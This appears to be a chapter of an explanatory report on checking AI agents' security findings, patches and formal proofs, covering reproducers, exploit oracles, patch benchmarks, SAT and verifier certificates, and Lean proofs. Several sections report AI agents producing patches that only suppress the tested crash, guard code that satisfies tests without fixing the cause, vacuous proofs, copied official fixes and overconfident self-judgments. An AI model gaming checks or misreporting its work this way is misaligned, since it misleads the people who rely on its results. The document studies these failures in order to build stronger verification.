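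A reader first needs a record of what the search covered. GAO asks auditors to explain how the items they tested relate to the whole population, and whether the results of a sample apply to the rest. Suppose a program has 3,000 functions and a reviewer finds no fault in 60 of them, picked at random. Even if the reviewer never misses a fault, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with faults in nearly 5% of the functions, or about 150. If an agent picked the 60 because they looked interesting, the calculation doesn't apply, and the report should draw conclusions only about those 60. Some agents in the Ethereum team's system track coverage to avoid repeating work, and such a record can also show readers what nobody has examined.

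The second requirement is a measure of how well the search finds faults that are there. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the code contains a certain kind of fault, and let d be the probability that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that the fault is present after the search finds nothing is

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)].

If q is 50% and the search finds 90% of such faults, a clean result lowers the probability to about 9%. If the search finds only 20% of them, a clean result lowers it only to about 44%.

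To estimate d, a team can plant faults in a copy of the code, or run the search on an old version whose faults are now known. An old version makes the test too easy if the model learned about those faults from public reports during its training. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a search finds all 10 planted faults, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

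The planted faults also need to resemble the ones that matter. The 98% detection rate in Kadaboina's pilot came from mechanical edits to short programs, so it is weak evidence of how well models detect subtle faults in a large system. Detection rates are also easy to raise by flagging more code. When Kadaboina counted a program as faulty if any one of three models from different companies flagged it, the models together caught all 100 faulty versions but also flagged 79% of the originals. A team should therefore measure detection with its gate in place. If the agents notice a planted fault but cannot build a reproducer for it, the gate rejects the candidate and the final report omits the fault, as it would a real one.

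For the decoder program, an adequate negative report might state that agents examined all 14 message decoders in the current release, under normal settings, for counts and lengths that do not match the message. It would add that the same agents, with the same gate, had found 18 of 20 planted faults of this kind. These figures are invented, but a reader could use figures like them to judge how much to trust the clean result. The report would not cover faults that appear only after a particular series of valid messages. Baxevanis warns that a single agent session is bad at finding these, and recommends using agents to suggest sequences for a separate test program to run.

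## Running code as evidence of a software flaw

When an agent claims that a program fails, someone else can run the program to check. Baxevanis considers no rule more important than the Ethereum team's requirement for a self-contained reproducer that someone other than its author can run against the real code.

Each part of the rule prevents a common mistake. A self-contained script can't depend on a file or setting left over on the agent's machine. The script must use the real code, so the agent can't test a simplified copy it wrote itself. And because someone else has to run the script, the agent can't rely on made-up output, like the debugger session in the false report to curl.

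### One candidate, step by step

In the decoder example, an agent claims that a message with a count of 10 but only 9 entries stops the program, and it supplies a script that sends such a message. Baxevanis describes the team's principles but not its exact procedure, so the details below are illustrative.

**Clean build.** The checker starts on an empty machine, fetches the source code at the revision given in the candidate finding, and builds it the way the project builds its releases. This avoids relying on the agent's own copy, where the agent may have removed a safety check as an experiment and forgotten to put it back. Baxevanis's team uses one environment and one procedure for building and running the code, so that "reproduces" means the same thing on every machine. The team also records each artifact's provenance.

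The checker starts the program, confirms that it answers an ordinary message, and then runs the script. Without that first message, a program that never started properly could look like one that had crashed.

**Detection.** The checker monitors the program itself and ignores anything the script prints. If the program exits within five seconds, the candidate has met its own test for success. Faults can be harder to see when the program keeps running, as it may when a decoder reads past the end of a message and picks up whatever bytes are there. Developers catch such errors with a *sanitizer*, a tool that adds checks to the program so that an improper memory access stops it at once. A sanitizer crash proves that the improper access happened, but not that the released program, which lacks those checks, would stop.

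To show that an attacker could reach the flaw, the script must do only what an attacker could do. The checker can enforce this by running the script on a separate machine whose only link to the program is an ordinary network connection.

The impact of a crash depends on what the program does afterward. If the program restarts by itself after 20 seconds and the attacker can send the message again each time, about three small messages a minute will keep it out of service. If the program blocks the sender's address after a malformed message, the attacker needs a new address for every crash, which makes the attack much harder to sustain.

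A machine can do most of the early steps in minutes, while a person usually needs longer to judge impact. It therefore makes sense to reject findings whose code doesn't run before anyone discusses how serious the flaw would be.

### A crash that only the debug build produces

Baxevanis's team keeps seeing candidates that pass a check for the wrong reason. These include valid formal proofs that establish nothing useful and crashes that happen only in a *debug build*, the version with extra checks that developers use for testing.

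Take a program that counts messages in a 32-bit counter. Such a counter has 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible values, from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If it holds the highest value and the program adds 1, the correct result is 4,294,967,296, which needs a 33rd bit. What happens next depends on the build:

| Build | Counter before | After adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | 4,294,967,295 | The program detects the overflow and stops |
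| Shipped | 4,294,967,295 | The program keeps the lowest 32 bits, so the counter reads 0, and carries on |

By default, the programming language Rust can produce a debug build that crashes on an input the shipped build handles without crashing. An agent that tests the debug build sees a real crash, with an error message and a line number, and can reproduce it every time. But the claim that an attacker can crash the program is false, because users run the shipped build.

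The jump to 0 may still be a fault. If the program uses the counter to give every message a unique number, it will start reusing old numbers. This is a different claim with a different invariant, so the agent would have to submit it as a new candidate, with a reproducer that shows a repeated number in the shipped build. A debug build can also hide a flaw, because it stops before the program does the damage that the shipped version would do.

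### Values that no real input can produce

In the counter example, a script could set the counter to 4,294,967,295 and then add 1, which bypasses the hardest part of the attack, getting the counter that high. If the program counts one message at a time, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages a second needs about 50 days to reach that value, and has to start again whenever the program restarts.

In the cases Baxevanis describes, the attack is impossible because every path an attacker controls rejects the harmful value before it reaches the flawed code. Suppose a function calculates the average response time of a program's peers by dividing the total time by the number of peers. A test that passes it an empty list will make the shipped build divide by zero and crash every time, on any machine. But if the program calls the function only after confirming that it has at least one peer, no outsider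 can trigger the crash.

That test is self-contained, uses real code and runs for people other than its author. Someone who applied the reproduction rule loosely would accept it, so the team checks reachability separately. Baxevanis warns that agents are often misleading about reachability because they describe chains of function calls that look reachable but aren't.

Limiting the reproducer to network messages, as in the decoder example, removes most of the problem. It also makes the agent's job harder, because its input has to pass every earlier check. Developers may still want to fix an unreachable fault, in case a later change removes the check that blocks access to it, but they can treat the fix as ordinary maintenance.

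### From a fault to an attack

A crash shows that something is wrong, but an attacker may gain nothing from it. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of evidence. A *proof of vulnerability* is a test that shows a program violating a security property when run in isolation. A *proof of exploitability* shows an attacker gaining a new capability against a deployed system, such as reading a protected file, bypassing a login or running code of the attacker's choice.

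A fault can have the first kind of proof but not the second if the test runs with privileges that an attacker would not have, or if the operating system blocks the attack. Some faults are also of little use to an attacker by themselves, such as one that reveals a single byte of memory.

Antiproof, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, looks for both kinds of proof. It begins with detectors, which are programs written by language models that search source code for patterns seen in earlier vulnerabilities. The detectors are deliberately broad. They found 64 of the 66 known flaws in two collections, but they flagged 32,705 places in the code. That is too many to review by hand, so an agent tries to build proofs for the candidates, and small programs called *oracles* check the results.

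Each oracle tests for one capability. To test for file reading, the oracle stores a randomly generated secret in a protected file on the target system and accepts a proof only if it returns that secret. If the secret has 128 random bits, for example, a guess has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success. To test for file writing, the oracle gives the agent a secret and later checks whether it has appeared in the protected place. The oracle for denial of service only checks whether the target has crashed, stopped responding or failed to finish, and uses no secret.

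This changes what people have to review. Shakevsky and colleagues reviewed the oracles and test environments by hand, and could then reuse each one for many candidates. An oracle also doesn't depend on the kind of flaw the agent used, because it checks only what the agent achieved.

Shakevsky and colleagues ran Antiproof on 50 open-source projects with 136 million lines of code. It produced 17,574 candidates. About 7% of that number led to an accepted proof of vulnerability and about 3% to an accepted proof of exploitability. The scan cost $2,828, or roughly $5.50 for each proof of exploitability. The results varied greatly between projects:

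| Project | Candidates | Proofs of vulnerability | Proofs of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD (operating system) | 4,118 | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD (operating system) | 3,828 | 180 | 3 |
| Fluent Bit (log collector) | 1,208 | 87 | 1 |
| QEMU (computer emulator) | 460 | 36 | 0 |
| vLLM (language-model server) | 251 | 56 | 49 |
| All 50 projects | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 |

Counting every proof of vulnerability as a possible attack would have given 180 for FreeBSD, where Antiproof demonstrated only 3 attacks. The other 177 vulnerabilities aren't necessarily harmless. As Shakevsky and colleagues point out, an oracle's rejection shows only that a particular proof failed. An attack may require combining several flaws, and some models refuse to work on attacks at all.

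It is also unclear how many of the 510 accepted proofs would work outside the test environments. The researchers had time to select only 100 for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, when they wrote the paper. Language models set up the test environments, inferring from each project's documentation how people normally deploy the software. If a model left out a protection that real deployments have, the oracle could accept an attack that works only in the test environment. The manual review should catch some of these errors. Maintainers can also reject a demonstrated attack because it falls outside the threats they try to defend against, though Shakevsky and colleagues note that attackers have sometimes exploited flaws that maintainers had dismissed.

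### Supplying the proof that advisories lack

Even published vulnerabilities often come without a working demonstration. GitHub's database published 1,560 reviewed security advisories in May 2026, more than in any earlier month. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) sampled these advisories and estimated that roughly half lacked a proof of exploitability. A developer who reads an advisory without one learns that someone reported a flaw, but not whether anyone could exploit it in their own installation.

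Ulysses, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to supply the missing proof for web applications. The agent runs on one machine, and the application runs on another with an oracle that checks whether attacks succeed. The agent can read the source code and send requests to the application, but it can't directly open the application's files, database or operating system. The oracle plants random values there and checks for eight effects, including reading a file, changing a database record and gaining an administrator's access. Some attacks make the application send a signal to a listening program. The agent has no network route to that program, so it can't send the signal itself.

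Once the oracle has confirmed an attack, another agent writes a script to reproduce it, and the researchers run the script again. The evidence that the attack worked is the signal that reached the oracle, because the script's success message isn't enough. One script published by Oke and colleagues would report success after almost any reply from the application except one error message.

The researchers tested Ulysses on 25 known flaws in real web applications, all disclosed after the models' training cutoff. When they gave it the public facts from the advisory, including the affected component but no proof, it demonstrated 10 of the 25. Four of those had no earlier working proof. It demonstrated 4 without the advisory and 3 with a code scanner's results in place of the advisory. They ran each condition only once per application, so the difference between 3 and 4 means little. Even with the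 advisories, a gate that relied on Ulysses would have rejected 15 real flaws.

In rConfig, a tool for managing network equipment, Ulysses had to find a flaw that let a logged-in user read files outside the permitted folder. Without the advisory, it found the vulnerable code, but a component that protects other parts of the program misled it, and it never established that an attacker could reach the flaw. With either the advisory or the scanner's results, it produced a working proof.

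An oracle that checks only the effect can confirm the wrong flaw. If an agent is supposed to demonstrate one file-reading flaw but exploits another, it still retrieves the planted secret. When Ulysses works from an advisory or scanner results, it therefore also checks that the successful request matches the reported flaw, for instance that the request uses the same part of the application. Neither Ulysses nor Antiproof can yet test flaws such as cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser.

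### When a language model judges the run

Oke and colleagues also tested how well the agents judged whether their own attacks had worked. They used 339 small test programs, of which 129 were vulnerable. Two scanners flagged possible flaws for the agents to start from, and 48% of one scanner's warnings and 54% of the other's were real. Only 42% of the successes claimed by the full system were real, compared with 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools, so the agents' judgments were less reliable than the scanner warnings.

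The paper gives the precision with the oracle as 100% "by construction", because an attack counts as successful only when the oracle has observed its effect. The figure is therefore not a measured result, and it is only as reliable as the oracle. Oke and colleagues think the agents judged so badly because they trusted their own reasoning about an effect they could not observe.

Having a separate model judge whether a test triggered a flaw helps less than one might hope. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (Kanchi, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 152 tests that an agent wrote to show that flaws in Java libraries affected the applications that use them. Of these, 141 compiled and 84 triggered the flaw. A second model read each test and the log from running it, then decided whether the flaw had been triggered. It was right on 103 of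 the 152 tests, or 68%. A judge that always answered yes would have been right on 84, or 55%.

In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) got better results with an agent that reads the code and generates proofs of concept before it reports anything. In their benchmark, 24 of its 31 reports (77%) were true. The three studies used different programs and measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But in all three, people still had to find many errors that a model had approved.

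A model may still be the only practical judge when nobody can write a program to recognize the effect. But if the claim is that an attacker can read a protected file, planting a secret in the file is simpler than using a model and gives the agent less opportunity to pass the check through persuasion.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Automatic checks of this kind also decided a large public competition. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered autonomous systems that had to find and repair flaws the organizers had planted in real open-source projects.

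To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. Finding a flaw earned up to two points, and a working patch earned up to six. The patched program had to withstand the triggering input and still pass tests of its normal functions. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

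### Evidence that a flaw is fixed

A reproducer is weaker evidence for a repair than for a flaw, because other inputs may still crash the patched program. In the decoder example, a patch that rejects every message with a count of 10 would prevent the script from crashing the program, but a message with a count of 11 and 9 entries would still crash it. A patch that rejects all messages would also prevent the crash, but would make the program useless.

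Many tests of AI-written patches nevertheless rely on a single triggering input. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in an earlier benchmark, SEC-bench. According to the paper, this score may overstate the agent's ability to repair flaws. The flaws were public, so the model may have remembered the developers' patches, and a patch can pass by suppressing the one crash that the benchmark tests.

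Researchers at Northwestern University applied a stricter test to patches for 112 real security bugs by running the tests that each project's maintainers had written for their own fix. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), the newest of three Claude models wrote patches that stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. In an example from the programming language PHP, one patch corrects the logic, while another returns an error whenever the inputs look unusual. The second patch stops the crash but breaks calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches pass PHP's existing tests, but only the first passes the test written for the fix.

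The stricter test also gave wrong results. One agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file. Other agents looked up the answer, including one with web access that fetched the official fix within its first four steps. That patch may work, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can repair a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

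In the FLAWED study, 1Password's research team tested patches for six recent vulnerabilities, all of which had needed complex fixes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches under varying instructions, some of them deliberately wrong. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the rest:

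| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows blocked access to the dangerous code without removing it. Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, had a flaw that let user input reach a component that could run code. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the input before it got there, which may stop the reproducer's input but might still let another through. The correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. Mierczuk and colleagues also found patches that closed only some of the vulnerable paths, and guard code that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

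The percentages are open to question because language models graded the patches. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model also graded it, and the researchers averaged the two grades. A hostile critique, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), highlights the paper's own finding that the automated grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

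The same critique reports that the official fix for Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, contained a small error, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. The graders had been told to treat the uncorrected fix as the right answer. Of 783 AI patches for Copy Fail, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught 24 of them. A comparison with the corrected code had revealed the error without a model's judgment.

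*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticizes the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research, and calls for a correction or retraction. The grading errors on Copy Fail were mostly missed defects, so they don't suggest that the patches were better than reported. The study can't show how AI patches compare with human ones because no human developers attempted the same repairs. The software flaws it used were also unusually hard. The share of clean fixes rose to just 31% with carefully checked guidance and fell to 15% with incorrect information, so wrong guidance explains only part of the poor result. 1Password now accepts that the limits it placed on the models may have held them back.

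Anthropic, whose model was one of the two, advised 1Password that people should verify patches by running them rather than reading them, and that experts should still do the final review. To test the decoder, a checker could send one message for each count from 0 to 20, always with 9 entries. The patched program should accept only the message with a count of 9 and keep running after all the others. The checker should also run the original script on the unpatched version to confirm that the script still works. A reviewer would then have to read the patch and check the program's other 13 decoders, which may be missing the same comparison.

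## Proofs and certificates that a program can check

Testing the patched decoder on 21 messages shows only how it handles those 21. A claim about every possible message needs a proof, and a program can check the proof only if the proof follows a fixed format. Evidence in such a format is called a *certificate*. Developers of automated solvers, which answer logical questions too large to work through by hand, have long worked with certificates.

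### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a proof

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values for a formula's variables that make the whole formula true. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs, among other things. The formula is a list of *clauses*, and at least one part of every clause has to be true. If suitable values exist, the formula is *satisfiable*, and the values are the certificate. A checker substitutes them into the formula and goes through the clauses once to confirm that each is true.

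Consider a formula with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Making x and y both true satisfies the first three clauses but not the fourth. Every other choice also fails one clause, so the formula is *unsatisfiable*. Here a checker could simply try all four combinations. With 300 variables there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, so the solver has to supply a derivation instead:

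5. x (from 1 and 2: if y is false, clause 1 requires x, and if y is true, clause 2 does)
6. not x (from 3 and 4, in the same way)
7. a contradiction (from 5 and 6)

These three lines are the certificate. The checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones without considering how the solver found them, because solvers are complicated programs in which bugs "routinely occur" (Altmanninger, 2020, *Frying the Egg Roasting the Chicken*).

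For some formulas, the shortest proof that uses only steps like these grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Modern formats allow other kinds of step that shorten many such proofs, but size is still a problem. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* notes that a few runs in 2014 produced proofs larger than 100 gigabytes, which filled the available storage.

The SAT Competition, which compares solvers on thousands of runs, began requiring proofs in its main single-processor "unsatisfiable" tracks in 2013. Under that year's rules (SAT Competition, 2013), a solver had solved a problem only if it delivered both the answer and the complete certificate within the time and memory limits, so a correct "unsatisfiable" answer without a proof counted as unsolved.

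SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* currently requires proofs of unsatisfiability in the Main track. A single incorrect proof disqualifies the solver from every award. The Parallel and Cloud tracks require variable values for satisfiable formulas but no proofs for unsatisfiable ones, so anyone using an "unsatisfiable" result from those tracks has to trust the solver.

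Each team chooses one of several checkers listed in the SAT Competition's *Output Format*. Typically, a fast program adds missing detail to the solver's proof, and then a second program, which has been proved correct, checks the detailed version. A bug in the fast program may cause the second one to reject a good proof, but it can't make a satisfiable formula pass as unsatisfiable.

### Witnesses for claims about programs

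Software verifiers check, for example, whether a program always terminates or ever reads memory it shouldn't. SV-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, ran 61 verifiers on C programs in 2026, with 36,402 tasks. According to Beyer and Strejček's (2026) *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, a verifier has to support its result with a *witness*, which other programs called validators then try to confirm.

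If the verifier reports that a program violates a property, the witness helps the validator find a run that fails. If it reports that the property holds, the witness contains facts that make the proof easier. Suppose a program starts with i = 0 and adds 1 as long as i is below 10, and the verifier reports that i never exceeds 10. A useful witness would be the statement that i is at most 10 at the start of each pass, which saves the validator from having to discover it. The validator checks that the statement is true at first, and that a pass beginning with i below 10 leaves i at 10 or less.

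| Verifier's answer | Right, witness confirmed | Right, witness not confirmed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property holds | +2 | 0 | −32 |
| The program violates it | +1 | 0 | −16 |

The penalties discourage guessing even without witnesses. If a verifier is right with probability p, answering "holds" gains points on average only when 2p > 32(1 − p), so p must exceed 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for "violates" is the same. Although the organizers know the expected answers, they award no points for a correct answer that no validator confirms. Outside a competition, nobody knows the expected answers, and the witness may be the only thing available to check.

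Checking should also take less processor time than solving. A verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time per task, and for 2026 the organizers cut the limit for validating a "holds" witness from 15 minutes to 5. Beyer and Strejček want the shorter limit to encourage witnesses that are substantially easier to check than the original problem is to solve.

Validators can disagree, however. In the 2026 competition, they analyzed 229,118 witnesses from C programs, and for most of these nobody knew in advance whether the witness was good. The organizers settled such cases by a vote, which required at least two validators to reach a decision and 75% of them to agree. If the vote failed, the witness didn't count toward the validators' scores. Such a vote gives weaker assurance about a witness than a checker that has itself been proved correct gives about a SAT proof.

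Some claims have no usable format yet. SV-COMP doesn't support "holds" witnesses for memory safety, or for several groups of programs that use arrays or floating-point numbers. In those categories, a verifier receives its two points for any answer that matches the expected one. A gate with the same gap would have to either accept such claims on trust or reject them all.

### How Lean checks a mathematical proof

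A *proof assistant* is a program for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. In Lean, one of the most widely used, the author states a theorem in a formal language and then builds the proof, usually with help from automated procedures or an AI model. These tools produce a complete proof in Lean's basic language, and a comparatively small program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether a person or a model.

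On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding the argument. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, nevertheless certified the proof the day after its release.

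They still had to trust the kernel, among other things. A bug in it could let a false proof through, so they checked the proof with several kernels, including some written in different programming languages. Two of these kernels came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The groups also checked an exported copy of the proof that cannot run code, because Lean source files can run code while Lean processes them, and malicious code might interfere with the check.

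Axioms are the statements Lean accepts without proof. Lean's library relies on a few standard ones, but an author can add others, including the theorem to be proved. Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will process the rest of the file with a warning. When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry". That rules out one kind of gap, but a reader also needs the list of axioms each theorem depends on. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked this list for the Riemann proof after compiling 175,187 Lean modules.

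Definitions can be harder to judge because they may look familiar but mean something else. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose an agent describes a bank balance as a natural number and proves that no withdrawal makes it negative. The theorem holds whatever the program does, because natural numbers are never negative. If the real program stores balances as ordinary integers, a customer with 3 euros might still be able to withdraw 5.

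Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* states that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is fair for the proof's individual steps, but even programs without bugs would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People therefore had to confirm that the formal statement matched the accepted Riemann hypothesis. This was manageable because the hypothesis takes one sentence to state and mathematicians agree on what it means.

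### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A specification for software is usually longer and newer, and mistakes in it are easier to miss. Suppose every message to the decoder should begin with an 8-byte header, and an agent sets out to prove that the decoder handles shorter messages safely. It reuses a definition of "well-formed message" from elsewhere in the project and proves this theorem:

for every message m, if m is well-formed and length(m) < 8, the decoder never reads past the end of m.

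The definition of "well-formed", in another file, requires length(m) ≥ 8. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Take any message m that meets both assumptions.
2. Since m is well-formed, its length is at least 8.
3. By the other assumption, its length is less than 8, which is a contradiction.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the decoder never reads past the end of m.

The kernel accepts this proof because every step is valid. But no message can meet both assumptions, so the theorem is *vacuously true*, meaning that it holds only because it covers no messages. Its proof never uses the decoder's code, and the same argument would prove that the decoder *always* reads past the end.

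A gate can catch this case by requiring the agent to supply one example that meets all the assumptions. Here the agent couldn't do so, since a 5-byte message isn't well-formed and a 12-byte message isn't short. The requirement doesn't catch assumptions that are merely too narrow. If only the empty message met them, the agent could supply it, but the theorem would still be nearly useless.

The conclusion may also be too weak. An agent might prove that a sorting function always returns a list in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list also meets that specification, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same entries as the input.

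The Ethereum Foundation's security team keeps running into proofs that leave the important behavior unconstrained. Baxevanis describes some whose statements hold whatever the code does, and others whose statements are weaker than the property the team wanted. Because agents produce such proofs so quickly, Baxevanis wants the check for them to be automatic.

One automatic check is to break the code on purpose and rerun the proof. If the team removes the decoder's comparison between count and length and the proof still passes, the theorem doesn't depend on that comparison. If the proof fails, that suggests the theorem does depend on it, though the proof may have failed for a trivial reason, such as a renamed function.

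Someone other than the agent can also choose the statement to be proved before the agent starts work. On a public leaderboard run by Lean, reviewers examine each new problem before it enters the benchmark, and a program then verifies the submitted solutions. A solver therefore can't quietly replace a problem it finds too hard with an easier one.

Baxevanis notes that in some formally verified systems, the machine-checked proof covers a model of the program, and the developers only assume that the deployed code matches it. More of the agents' candidate findings survive scrutiny in these systems than in mature, heavily audited code. To find a mismatch between the code and the model, an agent has to test the deployed program, since rechecking the proof would only confirm that it holds for the model.

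### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains that the manuscripts form 372 groups, and that a group can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so they don't correspond to 722 solved problems.

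Most of the results had no Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports checkable code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 if each problem has one main result. The two counts may use different methods, and OpenAI had said it would add more Lean proofs over time. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about 50% of the results without full verification, but the statement doesn't define "full".

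OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It promises to publish corrections as new versions, keep the old ones available and withdraw what it can't repair. It had gone further with the ten solutions in August, taking responsibility in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* for the correctness of the proofs, all of which it had helped put into Lean.

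OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and made its first withdrawals within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) by the blogger thezvi. Formalizing the invalid argument in Lean would probably have exposed the sign error, because Lean's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

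Accounts differ on who found it. OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts. If outside readers found it, they did part of the checking that OpenAI had left undone.

Independent checking has gone furthest on the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. The weaker version requires only that no zero has a real part above some fixed boundary less than 1. One OpenAI manuscript claims a boundary of 7/8, and another, which people edited for readability, claims 11/12. By 19 October, human experts had worked through the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

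Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. Dunn knows the methods unusually well because he helped develop techniques used in the proof, which also gives him a stake in its success. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton (2026) found no completed journal review of both manuscripts as of 29 October.

Alpöge's later proof also bears on these manuscripts, because if all the important zeros have real part 1/2, none lies beyond 7/8 or 11/12, and both boundaries are correct. OpenAI's arguments for them could still contain a mistake, since a certificate for a stronger theorem can show that a claim is true without showing that someone else's proof of it is valid.

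Thezvi argues that the model's own verification must be good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they had found few. The low number of mistakes found is reasonable evidence about the manuscripts that specialists have worked through, but weak evidence about the rest, because many are over 100 pages long and some are barely readable. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out as a journal editor.

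Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI filtered out a convincing but false solution from the model, so they have little basis for estimating how many such solutions remain among the results.

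When a result has a Lean proof, readers can concentrate on the theorem and its definitions, but they still have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters. Understanding it takes even longer. After the Riemann proof had passed every check, the mathematician James Maynard pointed out that someone still needed to extract its essential ideas. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, continued to list the problem as open.

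### Proof-carrying outputs

Certificates may also help with everyday decisions that must follow written rules. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose *proof-carrying output*, in which an AI system returns an answer together with a proof that the answer complies with a published rule. They built working examples for tax computation, the behavior of autonomous vehicles and the transparency of recommendations.

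A named authority first publishes the rule as a formula φ that a program can always evaluate. If x stands for the signed inputs and y for the system's output, the output complies exactly when φ(x, y) = 1. An invented income tax could charge 10% on the first 10,000 euros and 20% on anything above that. The formula would be

φ(x, y) = 1 exactly when y = 0.10 × min(x, 10,000) + 0.20 × max(x − 10,000, 0).

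For an income of 25,000, the tax is 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000. A system can prove that an answer of 4,000 complies, but it can't prove that 3,500 does.

Rules for vehicles have to describe change over time, so Avni and colleagues use *signal temporal logic*, a language for conditions on measurements such as speed. A rule might require that whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 20 meters during a one-minute drive, the speed falls below 30 km/h within two seconds. A checker can test a recording of the drive against this rule. For recommendations, a rule might require a system to rank products by price alone unless it labels one as an advertisement. These two illustrative rules show how much detail a formula needs.

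Before anyone acts on the answer, an independent validator checks the proof. The person or company responsible then records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof, validator version and time in an append-only ledger. The commitment hides its contents until an audit, when the owner reveals the proof. An auditor can then confirm that nobody altered the answer or wrote the proof afterward.

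Avni and colleagues consider this record their main contribution to security. The proof adds little for a calculation as short as the invented tax, because a checker could evaluate the formula again. The record is still useful, since recalculating the tax doesn't show which answer a company relied on at the time.

The scheme excludes free-form prose and doesn't establish that the inputs are genuine or that the formula is correct. A signed income statement, for example, may still contain the wrong amount. To help systems write the proofs, Avni and colleagues suggest that regulators publish small language models trained on example cases with proofs. The check would reject a faulty proof from such a model, but it wouldn't catch a faulty translation of the law into φ.

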